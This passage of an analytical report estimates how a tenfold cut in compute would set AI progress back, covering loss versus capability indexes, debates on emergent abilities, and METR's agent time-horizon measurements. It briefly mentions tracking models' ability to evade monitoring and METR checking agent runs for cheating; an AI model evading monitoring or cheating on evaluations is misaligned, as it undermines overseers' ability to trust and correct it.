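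Kaplan would keep loss as one of several measures. He also wants companies to track the overall capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

### How much progress leaves loss unchanged

Kaplan's examples come from a few models whose developers happened to improve RL while keeping a similar base. Ivanov looked for the typical pattern, using the 19 open reasoning models whose losses he had measured. He fitted a formula of this form:

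ECI = *a* − *b* × loss + *c* × release date

The coefficient *c*, the yearly rise in scores among models with equal loss, was 6.9 points, with a 95 percent interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The overall frontier of open reasoning models rose by 13.3 points a year, so progress at fixed loss was 52 percent as fast, with an interval from 35 to 75 percent. Loss and release date together explained 90 percent of the variation in scores.

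Loss predicts benchmark scores among models from about the same time. Between models a year apart, much of the difference in scores comes from factors other than loss, mainly RL and longer reasoning. Ivanov concludes that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress if the same relation held for closed frontier models. He is unsure that it does, especially since companies under a cap would put more effort into whatever the cap didn't cover.

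The sample is also small, and results for individual companies varied more than the overall figure, though their error bars included the 52 percent estimate. Developers with good pretraining teams may also have good RL teams, in which case some of the gains the formula attributes to loss come from RL.

If pretraining stopped improving after a cut and RL kept raising scores at Ivanov's rate of 6.9 points a year, developers would regain nine points in roughly 1.3 years. This happens to match the recovery time from Ho and colleagues, but their figure includes better pretraining methods at fixed compute, which Ivanov's rate leaves out. Ivanov's rate also includes gains from the growing amounts of compute that developers spent on RL, which a cut would reduce. Recovery would therefore take longer than 1.3 years if most of the gains in RL came from extra chips, and could be faster if pretraining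 methods also kept improving.

### Why scores didn't jump when loss fell

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham estimate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before, or four to ten times faster depending on the fit. If lower loss means higher scores, capability indexes should have started rising faster at about the same time. But neither the ECI nor METR's index, the MCI, shows a break in trend then, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

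In a research note of December 5, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest an explanation. Models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which include the text they write while reasoning. A developer can improve this ability without changing the base model's loss much, and the improvement raises benchmark scores when models can write as much as they need. The share of improvement in OpenAI's models that came from better base models, rather than better use of output tokens, has changed over time.

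In a made-up example, two models have the same loss and the same score when each may write 1,000 tokens. Each doubling of that limit adds one index point to the first model's score and two to the second's. At 64,000 tokens, after six doublings, the second model is six points ahead, which is about five months of progress at 14 points a year. Researchers who looked only at loss would see no difference between the models.

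On this account, OpenAI's scores rose in 2024 and 2025 because its models learned to make better use of long reasoning, while loss barely changed. In 2026 more of the gain came from pretraining, so loss fell quickly and scores kept rising at a similar pace. The note is a hypothesis that METR has reviewed less thoroughly than its reports, but it fits Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4o and o3 well. Anthropic's record gives it only limited support. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss was already falling in earlier years, when OpenAI's was fairly flat.

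If METR's researchers are right, the effect of a compute cut depends on whether a developer loses training or inference compute. In the made-up example, limiting each model to a tenth as many tokens would lower the first model's score by about 3 points and the second's by about 7. A cut in training compute would weaken the base model, but the developer could make up for some of that by having the model reason for longer. The better the model uses extra tokens, the more the developer can recover and the more it depends on having enough inference chips.

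### Index points have no natural unit

The scale of the capability index is arbitrary. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what a capability score of 3 means. Their formula fits the data equally well if we double every capability and difficulty and halve every slope, or if we add the same amount to every capability and difficulty. Going from 120 to 130 may also not be as large an improvement as going from 160 to 170, because the assumed shape of the S-curve determines the spacing between scores, much as the design of an IQ test determines how far apart two people's results are.

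Most of this doesn't affect a conversion into time. If we double the scale, the slope *k* doubles from 0.168 to 0.336 and the frontier gain doubles from 0.55 to 1.10, so their ratio still gives a setback of 0.70 years. Even if we stretched one part of the scale and squeezed another, as long as the models stayed in the same order, a weakened Claude Fable 5 would still rank near the best models of late 2025, and the setback would still be six or seven months. To date a weakened model, we only need a consistent ordering and a frontier that keeps moving up, so that each level of capability has one date. The ECI frontier has improved much more consistently than OpenAI's loss, which went back up in 2025.

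But the conversion also requires knowing what a model with a tenth of the compute would score. AI companies can find out by training smaller models with their current methods, but the public calculation uses a slope from LLaMA models that score much lower. Because the scale has no fixed unit, that slope may not hold for today's best models. A tenfold cut in compute could lower their scores by more than nine points if the scale is stretched near the top, or by fewer if it is squeezed there.

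The ordering depends on which benchmarks go into the index. Ho and colleagues think their collection probably leans toward areas such as mathematics and reasoning. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, even though the questions would be the same. Newer tests tend to require longer chains of reasoning than older ones, so part of the acceleration since 2024 could come from a change in what the tests measure. That would make recent setbacks look shorter than with a fixed set of tests.

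Two models with the same index score can also have quite different abilities. Suppose a compute cut in June 2026 had pushed a developer back to 153 points, the level of Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Its new model would have combined a smaller base model with the RL methods of 2026. It would probably have been better than Gemini 3 Pro at programming, where RL had made the most progress, and worse at recalling facts, which depends more on the size of the base model. The seven-month setback would have been an average over skills, with some hardly affected and others set back much further.

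## Do some abilities appear suddenly as compute grows?

The setback of about eight months is an average over many skills. Some skills might disappear entirely instead of slipping back a little, if models trained with less than a certain amount of compute lack them. Researchers have argued about such abilities since 2022. Some of the jumps they first reported came from how they scored answers. Others remain under more lenient scoring, and nobody can reliably predict where the next one will appear.

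### The original claim

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. It plots scores from several families of language models against training compute. On dozens of tasks, models did no better than random guessing until compute reached some level, and then did much better. Extending the flat part of such a curve would have wrongly predicted that larger models would fail too.

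| Task | Model that first succeeded | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Using step-by-step reasoning to solve math word problems | LaMDA, 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
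| TruthfulQA, questions chosen to trip up GPT-3 | Gopher, 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context, a test of word meaning | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

With a tenth of the compute it used to train its largest GPT-3 model, OpenAI could still have trained the smaller GPT-3 model that could add three-digit numbers. Going by the table, it would not have had a model that could add four- or five-digit numbers or score better than chance on MMLU.

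The Word in Context test shows how hard these jumps were to foresee. When GPT-3 failed it, its developers suspected the network design or the training objective was the cause, and suggested training a different kind of model. PaLM later passed with about eight times GPT-3's compute and no such change.

The compute levels in the table depend on the model and how it was trained, as well as on the task. LaMDA needed more than four times as much compute as GPT-3 for three-digit arithmetic. Training on written instructions made models worse at 7 × 10²¹ FLOP or less and helped only at about 10²³ FLOP, but other researchers soon got it to help smaller models of another design. Better data also reduces the compute needed. Meta's LLaMA-13B beat the largest GPT-3 model on MMLU with less training compute. If a threshold exists, it is therefore better to state it in effective compute than in FLOP.

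### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that most of these jumps came from harsh scoring. Suppose a task takes *n* steps, the model gets each step right with probability *p*, and one mistake spoils the answer. If mistakes are independent, then

chance of success = *p*ⁿ

For a 20-step answer, a model that is right 80 percent of the time at each step succeeds 1 percent of the time. At 90 percent per step it succeeds 12 percent of the time, at 95 percent it succeeds 36 percent of the time, and at 99 percent it succeeds 82 percent of the time. Someone who saw only the final scores would think the model had suddenly learned the task. (Mistakes aren't really independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the formula matched the reported curves fairly well.)

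"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When only a completely correct answer earned credit, performance on longer answers jumped as the models grew. When the score instead counted the wrong digits in the same answers, performance improved smoothly with size. With enough test questions to detect rare successes, even small models scored above chance under the all-or-nothing rule. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a hundred questions.

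Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that had supplied many of the original examples. Over 92 percent of its claimed emergent abilities appeared under two of its 39 scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the reference answer, and the other gives full credit if the model's top choice is correct and none otherwise. The researchers could also produce "emergent" abilities in image models by choosing a strict enough rule.

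Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the probability small models gave to correct answers rose with scale even while their scores stayed near chance. But they pointed out that this didn't show at what scale the scores would rise, and that exact-match scoring couldn't explain jumps on multiple-choice tests.

Harsh scoring alone also doesn't make a curve very steep. To go from 1 percent to 82 percent on the 20-step task, a model has to reduce its loss per step (the negative logarithm of *p*) about 22-fold. If that loss fell only as fast as reducible pretraining loss, with Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent of 0.154, the rise would take almost nine tenfold increases in compute. With an exponent of 0.3, it would take four and a half. On MMLU, the models in the original study rose from chance to clearly above chance within a 30-fold to 50-fold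 increase in compute. For harsh scoring to produce a rise that steep, errors on the task must fall much faster than general loss.

### Abilities that wait for a certain loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) looked for jumps in a more controlled setting. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 sets of questions. They also tested the three main models, which had 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters, at regular intervals during training.

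Models with the same pretraining loss had about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the test sets, scores improved steadily from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and grade-school math problems in English and Chinese), all three models scored near chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. Another 28 models, none trained with more than about 2 × 10²² FLOP, stayed close to chance on all four.

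The threshold remained when the two exams were scored by the probability that the models gave to the correct option, which was also flat until loss fell to 2.2. Another continuous measure, the Brier score, did improve earlier. It sums the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. But it can improve without any gain in knowledge. On a question with four options, a model with no knowledge of the answer has an average Brier score of 1.5 if it always puts all its probability on a random option, and 0.75 if it gives each option 25 percent.

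Once loss fell below 2.2, scores rose gradually, so the curves bend but don't jump. A compute cut that pushes a model back past a bend erases all its progress on the task, but a model that had only just passed the bend loses little.

The link between loss and ability holds only when the training data stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on this link, but adds that it can be hard to know in advance which abilities a model will have at a given loss. A developer could therefore predict a larger model's loss very accurately and still be surprised by what the model can do.

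### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Multiple-choice scores can also change irregularly because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the correct one. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.02 and the only other option 0.01, so it answers correctly. A larger model gives them 0.06 and 0.07, so it gets the question wrong even though it gives the correct answer three times the probability that the small model did.

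In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters across five model families and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how closely the score followed training compute. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the raw probability of the correct answer followed compute closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90 percent of questions. When they divided that probability by the total probability of all the answer options, only about 40 percent of questions had a correlation that high. Scoring the top choice as right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

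Switching to the Brier score barely improved predictability, although the score is continuous and had smoothed out the jumps in the 2023 study. A continuous score can still be unpredictable if it depends on the probabilities a model assigns to wrong answers, because forecasting the score also requires forecasting how each of those probabilities changes with compute.

### Luck in training

Most plots of ability against compute show a single training run at each size. If the outcome depends partly on luck, a jump between two sizes may only mean that the smaller run was unlucky. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small Transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The Transformers differed only in the random seed, which determines a network's initial parameters and the order of its training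 data.

At many sizes, some networks learned a general method and others did not, so the results formed two clusters. The probability of success rose gradually with size. The most common result therefore jumped from failure to success at a certain size, while the average rose much more smoothly. The two clusters remained when a continuous error measure replaced exact matching. There was also a real minimum size, since successful runs appeared abruptly once the networks had three layers.

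Repeating this with large models would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues erased the final layers of two existing models and retrained them with 80 random seeds. MMLU questions made up a tenth of the training text. Some copies of the 500-million-parameter model scored near zero because they never learned to answer in the required format, while others reached at least the 25 percent expected from guessing. All copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around that level or higher. Part of the well-known jump on MMLU may therefore come from learning how to take a multiple-choice test rather than learning the subjects.

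Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside models at the moment an ability appeared. They used the public Pythia models, which include ten versions of each size, trained with different random seeds. In one task, the model had to recognize a repeating sequence and continue it. Some small models never learned this, but all ten versions with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did. Larger models learned it earlier on average. The probability of the correct token stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next.

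The cause was a change in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a Transformer uses. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the new attention patterns into the version saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the ability. So the jump reflected a real change in the models and wasn't just an effect of scoring. But the largest of these models took only about a millionth of the compute of the largest known training run, and the tasks were very simple.

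The 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* takes a similar view of the debate overall. Scoring explains some of the reported jumps, but researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal workings. Researchers don't yet know which jumps in behavior reflect a real change inside the model.

If luck plays a part at the frontier too, a compute cut lowers the chance that a given training run produces a particular ability. This would affect the frontier less than any one developer, because the frontier consists of the best models from several developers. If each of five developers had an independent 30 percent chance of getting the ability in its next model, the chance that at least one would get it is 83 percent.

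### Can developers predict a single task?

If developers could predict an ability's score from compute, they could work out how a tenfold cut in compute would affect it. Recent attempts at such predictions have had mixed results. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39 percent) improved predictably as pretraining loss fell. On the others, scores jumped, fluctuated, showed no trend, or got worse for at least part of the range. Small differences in set-up could change the pattern. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell as models improved in one laboratory's results but followed a clean curve in another's, even though both had trained on the same text collection.

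Researchers at Apple had more success. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, carried out 130 training runs and described accuracy *Q* on each of 12 benchmarks as a function of compute *C*:

−ln(*Q*) = *A* / *C*^*α*

They fitted *A* and *α* separately for each benchmark, using runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and then predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on math word problems. Predicting loss first and then converting it to accuracy gave errors more than twice as large, because mistakes in the first step grew in the second.

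The formula has the same form as the 20-step example. If *α* were 0.3, a tenfold cut in compute would double −ln(*Q*) and so square the accuracy. A score of 90 percent would fall to 81 percent, 50 percent to 25 percent, and 10 percent to 1 percent.

These results don't contradict the less encouraging ones as much as they seem to, because the formula predicts well how an ability grows once it has appeared, but not when it will appear. Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored within five points of chance, and kept the training method and data mixture fixed. Even then, predictions became reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differed from task to task. Models trained on a collection of ordinary web text stayed at chance on programming and mathematics.

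Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, attempted a longer forecast. They used the first 80,000 training steps of OLMo-3-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, to predict its scores after 1.4 million steps, or about 18 times the compute. They compared predictions from compute, from loss, and from a new measure of how well the model predicts each token in an expert-written solution. The table gives the errors for five of their ten benchmarks and the average for all ten.

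| Benchmark | Error from compute (points) | Error from loss (points) | Error from expert solutions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10.5 | 9.4 | 0.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 12.9 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| ARC Easy | 3.6 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| ARC Challenge | 7.1 | 13.1 | 2.2 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.0 | 8.6 | 6.9 |
| Average of ten | 5.5 | 5.9 | 2.4 |

The new measure roughly halved the average error. It works because a model that can't yet solve a problem may still recognize the right next step when shown the earlier ones. But Patel and colleagues tested it on a single training run, and training one model for longer isn't the same as training a larger one. The ten benchmarks are also fairly easy multiple-choice tests. On hard reasoning problems, the researchers showed that the measure changes smoothly during training, but they didn't use it to forecast the final scores.

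Average performance across many benchmarks is easier to predict than performance on a single one. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), the source of the 46 tasks above, proposed a formula linking loss to average performance and left individual tasks to future work.

All of this concerns pretraining, whereas much of the recent improvement in AI has come from RL. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 682 real training runs and used 11 language models and conventional forecasting methods to predict each run from its first 20 percent. On smooth loss curves, the best forecaster's error was 66 percent smaller than the error from assuming no further change. On RL runs, which mostly record how much reward the model earns, the best language model reduced this error by 43 percent and the best curve-fitting method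 by only 13 percent. None of the forecasters could reliably predict which runs would fail.

### What a step does to lost time

Even if every jump came from scoring, jumps could still matter, because people often use AI for tasks where one mistake can spoil the whole result, as it does under harsh scoring. A program with one serious bug may not run, and a proof with one false step is invalid. The next table shows what happens on the 20-step task if a tenfold cut in compute multiplies the loss per step by 1.4 (about the same as the rise in reducible pretraining loss), by 2, or by 10.

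| Accuracy per step before the cut | 20-step success before the cut | After, loss per step × 1.4 | After, × 2 | After, × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| 95% | 36% | 24% | 13% | 0% |
| 99% | 82% | 75% | 67% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 97% | 96% | 82% |

A cut in compute barely affects a model in the bottom row unless the model's loss per step is very sensitive to compute. The same cut can make models in the middle rows much less useful.

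A small drop in performance can rule out a use entirely if users require a minimum success rate. Suppose a company lets an AI agent work unsupervised only if it succeeds at least 80 percent of the time. A fall from 82 to 75 percent would end that use. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the general case, in which a score rises smoothly with the logarithm of scale but the ability counts as present only when the score is above some threshold. A tenfold cut in compute that takes the score below the threshold then has the all-or-nothing effect described in the first section, even though nothing in the model changed abruptly.

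We can still tell from the average setback which abilities are at risk. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a tenfold cut sets the frontier back about ten months, so it removes the abilities gained in those ten months and leaves the older ones. But we can't tell from the number of months whether those abilities were trivial or extremely important.

Recovery time also differs from one ability to another. Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples every year during the cut, so the frontier as a whole needs 2.1 years to recover. If the frontier had twice the effective compute an ability requires before the cut, the ability would return after 1.5 years. If it had nine times as much, the ability would return in about five weeks, and with more than ten times as much, the ability would never have disappeared.

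### When the steps average out

Many sudden steps can add up to a smooth curve. Suppose a frontier model has 100 abilities, each of which appeared suddenly, at compute levels scattered at random over ten orders of magnitude. Cutting compute tenfold then removes about 10 of them, usually between 7 and 13. The average score falls by about 10 percent, much as it would if every ability declined gradually. Pretraining loss may be smooth for the same reason. Baherwani and colleagues found that models learn individual abilities abruptly. If a model learns a very large number of small skills this way at different times, the loss averages over all of them.

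With fewer abilities, the average predicts the outcome less reliably. The expected loss is 10 percent however many there are, but if there were only five, there would be a 59 percent chance that the cut removed none of them. Someone who cares about one particular ability has a 90 percent chance of losing nothing and a 10 percent chance of losing it completely.

The steps also don't average out if they come at the same point. Du and colleagues found that four of their 12 test sets shared a threshold at a loss of about 2.2. A cut in compute that raised a model's loss from just below 2.2 to just above it would affect all four at once, whereas a cut of the same size elsewhere on the curve might not push any of them back to chance. Tasks may share a threshold because they depend on the same basic skill, such as following a chain of reasoning or answering in the required format.

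Jobs often require many abilities, and an AI can do such a job only once it has all of them. Suppose a job needs 20 abilities, and a tenfold cut in compute has an independent 10 percent chance of removing each one. The chance of keeping all 20 is 0.9 to the power 20, or 12 percent. The score on a benchmark that tested the 20 abilities separately would fall by only 10 percent on average.

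## Does the length of tasks AI agents can complete follow compute?

AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out a task from start to finish, need many abilities at once, and a failure in any of them can ruin the result. METR measures how long a task can be before agents fail more often than they succeed. That length and compute have both grown exponentially since 2019. A tenfold cut in training compute would probably reduce the task length about threefold at first, a setback of six to ten months. If a lack of chips also slowed research on algorithms, the reduction could grow to nearly tenfold within a few years, but the evidence for this is weaker.

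### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50 percent. Length is the time a skilled human needs to do the task. AI agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

METR measures human times by hiring professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asking them to finish each task as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR typically collected about four human attempts per task. METR had no valid human time for 29 percent of its 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate for those.

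METR runs an AI agent six times on each task, scores the results automatically and has people check suspicious runs for cheating. It then fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures:

ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *a* − *b* · log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the probability of success on a task that takes a human *t* minutes, *a* reflects the model's ability, and *b* sets how quickly success falls with each doubling of task length. When *p* is 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(*a*/*b*) minutes.

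A model with a two-hour 50% horizon and a *b* of 0.6 would succeed on 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be 24 minutes. METR finds that 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so the choice between them hardly affects estimates of how many years a cut in compute would delay progress.

A 50 percent success rate can come from a mix of tasks that a model always completes and tasks that it always fails. METR's first estimate of GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

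The tasks also differ from ordinary work in that they come with complete instructions and a clear test of success. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project could do in two hours. Each task must also be a single connected piece of work, so a thousand separate one-hour math problems count as one-hour tasks rather than one thousand-hour task.

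### How fast horizons have grown

Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced this measure in March 2025. By then, the horizon of the best models had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and remeasured 14 models. The table shows some of the results, along with a later estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

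| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

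The revision left the doubling time since 2019 at 197 days, partly because METR kept its old results for the three earliest models. For models since 2023, it shortened the doubling time by a fifth, from 165 to 131 days, mainly because the new tasks lowered the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Any estimate of lost time based on the post-2023 doubling time would also shrink by a fifth. For models since 2024, horizons doubled every 89 days.

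### Why METR struggles to measure the newest models

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs the model to fail enough of its tasks. By early 2026 it was running out of tasks that models failed. Only 31 of its tasks took humans eight hours or longer, and it had timed humans on five of those. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally, because the upper end of its uncertainty range is more than twelve times the lower end. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks couldn't give reliable measurements above 16 hours.

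METR updated its tests in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra had forecast 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a one in five chance of more than 40, so a 40-hour work week is at the edge of what Cotra thought likely.

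The new tests include much longer tasks and some that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. A model's time horizon is hard to measure on work like this because the method needs a clear line between success and failure and a reliable measure of how long each task takes a person.

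The update also uses METR's capability index, the MCI. Nguyen and Fithian point out that a similar index, the ECI, can combine many benchmarks because it doesn't tie a model's ability to human working time. For estimating lost time, the index's ability to distinguish the best models matters more than its arbitrary units.

### From compute to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derived a relation between the growth of compute and the growth of horizons. They began by assuming that a model's horizon *Y* depends only on its effective compute, which is training compute *C* times algorithmic efficiency *A*:

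*Y* = *F*(*AC*)

They didn't specify the function *F*, except that it has to be smooth. Differentiating the logarithm of both sides gives

growth of *Y* = *ε* × (growth of *C* + growth of *A*)

Growth here means the yearly change in a quantity's natural logarithm. The elasticity *ε* is the percentage by which the horizon grows when a developer uses 1 percent more training compute with the same algorithms.

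For the growth of *A*, they used a standard economic formula for the production of ideas, with experiment compute *E* as the only input:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) · *E*^*λ*

The exponent *λ* sets how much additional experiments help, and *β* sets how much harder new improvements become to find as *A* rises. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *E*^*λ*/*A*^*β*. If *E*^*λ* rises faster than *A*^*β*, progress speeds up until *A*^*β* keeps pace. If it rises more slowly, progress slows down. The growth rate therefore settles where the two rise equally fast, which gives

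growth of *A* = (*λ*/*β*) × growth of *E*

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate that this adjustment takes only months at current growth rates. They also assume that developers increase training and experiment compute together. Substituting into the earlier equation gives their main result:

growth of *Y* = *ε* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × growth of compute

The 1 in the brackets is the contribution of larger training runs, and *λ*/*β* is the contribution of the better algorithms that developers find with larger experiments. Horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so *ε* must have been constant over that period, which requires *F* to be a power law. If *ε* stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of horizons.

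### The test on Llama and Qwen

If *ε* is constant, plotting the logarithm of horizon against the logarithm of training compute should give a straight line for models that share the same algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 models and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. They estimated most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks. For Llama they also ran METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

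One shared slope explained most of the variation within the 30 data points, with an R² of 0.906 (1 would be a perfect fit). But horizons leveled off for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained all three Llama sizes on the same text, which left the larger models with less data for their size than a balanced run would use. The researchers corrected for this by using the loss formula from Hoffmann and colleagues to calculate the compute a balanced run would have needed to reach each model's loss. With the corrected compute values, the R² rose to 0.949 and the elasticity was about 0.454. The same imbalance may partly explain why Ho and colleagues found such a low slope for Llama 3.1 on the capability index.

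Some flattening remained, and a curve that allowed *ε* to fall as compute rises fitted better still, with an R² of 0.972. If *ε* does fall, cutting compute from today's level would shorten horizons by less than the straight line predicts, but developers would need more compute to regain each doubling of the horizon.

The data cover about four orders of magnitude of compute, but only two model families. These models probably had time horizons of a few minutes at most, since the stronger GPT-4o had one of about six minutes. Applying the result to today's agents means extrapolating from tasks that take minutes to tasks that take days.

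### What a tenfold cut does to horizons

With algorithms unchanged, a tenfold cut in training compute divides the horizon by 10^0.454, or about 2.8. A ten-hour horizon would fall to three and a half hours, a loss of 1.5 doublings. A developer that loses chips keeps its algorithms, so this estimate applies to the next model it trains.

The loss would then grow if algorithms improve only through experiments that need chips, as Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume. In OpenAI's record, horizons and compute rose at nearly the same rate, so in the long run horizons would change in proportion to compute. Keeping compute at a tenth of what it would otherwise have been would eventually cut horizons to a tenth as well, a loss of 3.3 doublings. The table converts both losses into time.

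| Doubling time of horizons | Immediate loss (1.5 doublings) | Long-run loss (3.3 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| 197 days (since 2019) | 0.8 years | 1.8 years |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 0.5 years | 1.2 years |
| 3.6 months (reported in November 2026) | 0.5 years | 1.0 years |
| 89 days (since 2024, from the January 2026 revision) | 0.4 years | 0.8 years |

The immediate losses in the lower rows may be too small. With an elasticity of 0.454, a doubling time of 131 days would require effective compute to grow 70-fold a year. If training compute grew fivefold, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 14-fold. RL may instead have raised the elasticity, making horizons respond more strongly to effective compute. If effective compute still grew about 17-fold a year, the elasticity would have to be 0.68. A tenfold cut would then immediately shorten horizons by 2.3 doublings, and the setback would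 again be 0.8 years.

If physical compute grows fivefold a year, developers had a tenth of today's amount 1.4 years ago. The long-run column is close to that figure because, in these equations, a developer with a tenth of the usual compute eventually falls behind in algorithms too.

Suppose compute drops tenfold once and then resumes growing fivefold a year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker cite an estimate for OpenAI that puts *λ*/*β* at about 0.95. If *λ* is 1, a value used only for illustration, horizons are 1.5 doublings behind at the start, 2.3 after one year and 2.8 after two, and the gap settles at 2.9. This limit is slightly below 3.3 because these estimates make the long-run response a little weaker than one-for-one.

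Including human researchers' contribution makes little difference when compute growth slows, but considerably more after a one-time cut. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker calculate that if compute growth halved while OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, horizon growth would fall by about 45 percent instead of 50, and they conclude that leaving out researchers barely affects their forecasts. With the same numbers, a one-time cut with no loss of staff produces a gap that settles at 2.0 doublings (0.7 years at the 131-day rate) instead of 2.9.

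Cutting compute to a tenth and holding it there, as in Buterin's proposal, has a much larger effect in these equations, because horizon growth eventually fades if compute doesn't grow. With the same illustrative values and no contribution from researchers, algorithms would need about 64 years to make up for the lost compute. They would need 1.8 years if they kept improving at the 3.5-fold yearly rate that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker infer from METR's data (95 percent interval about twofold to 37-fold). Almost nobody would expect a 64-year recovery, and the estimate depends heavily on the assumption that only chips produce better algorithms.

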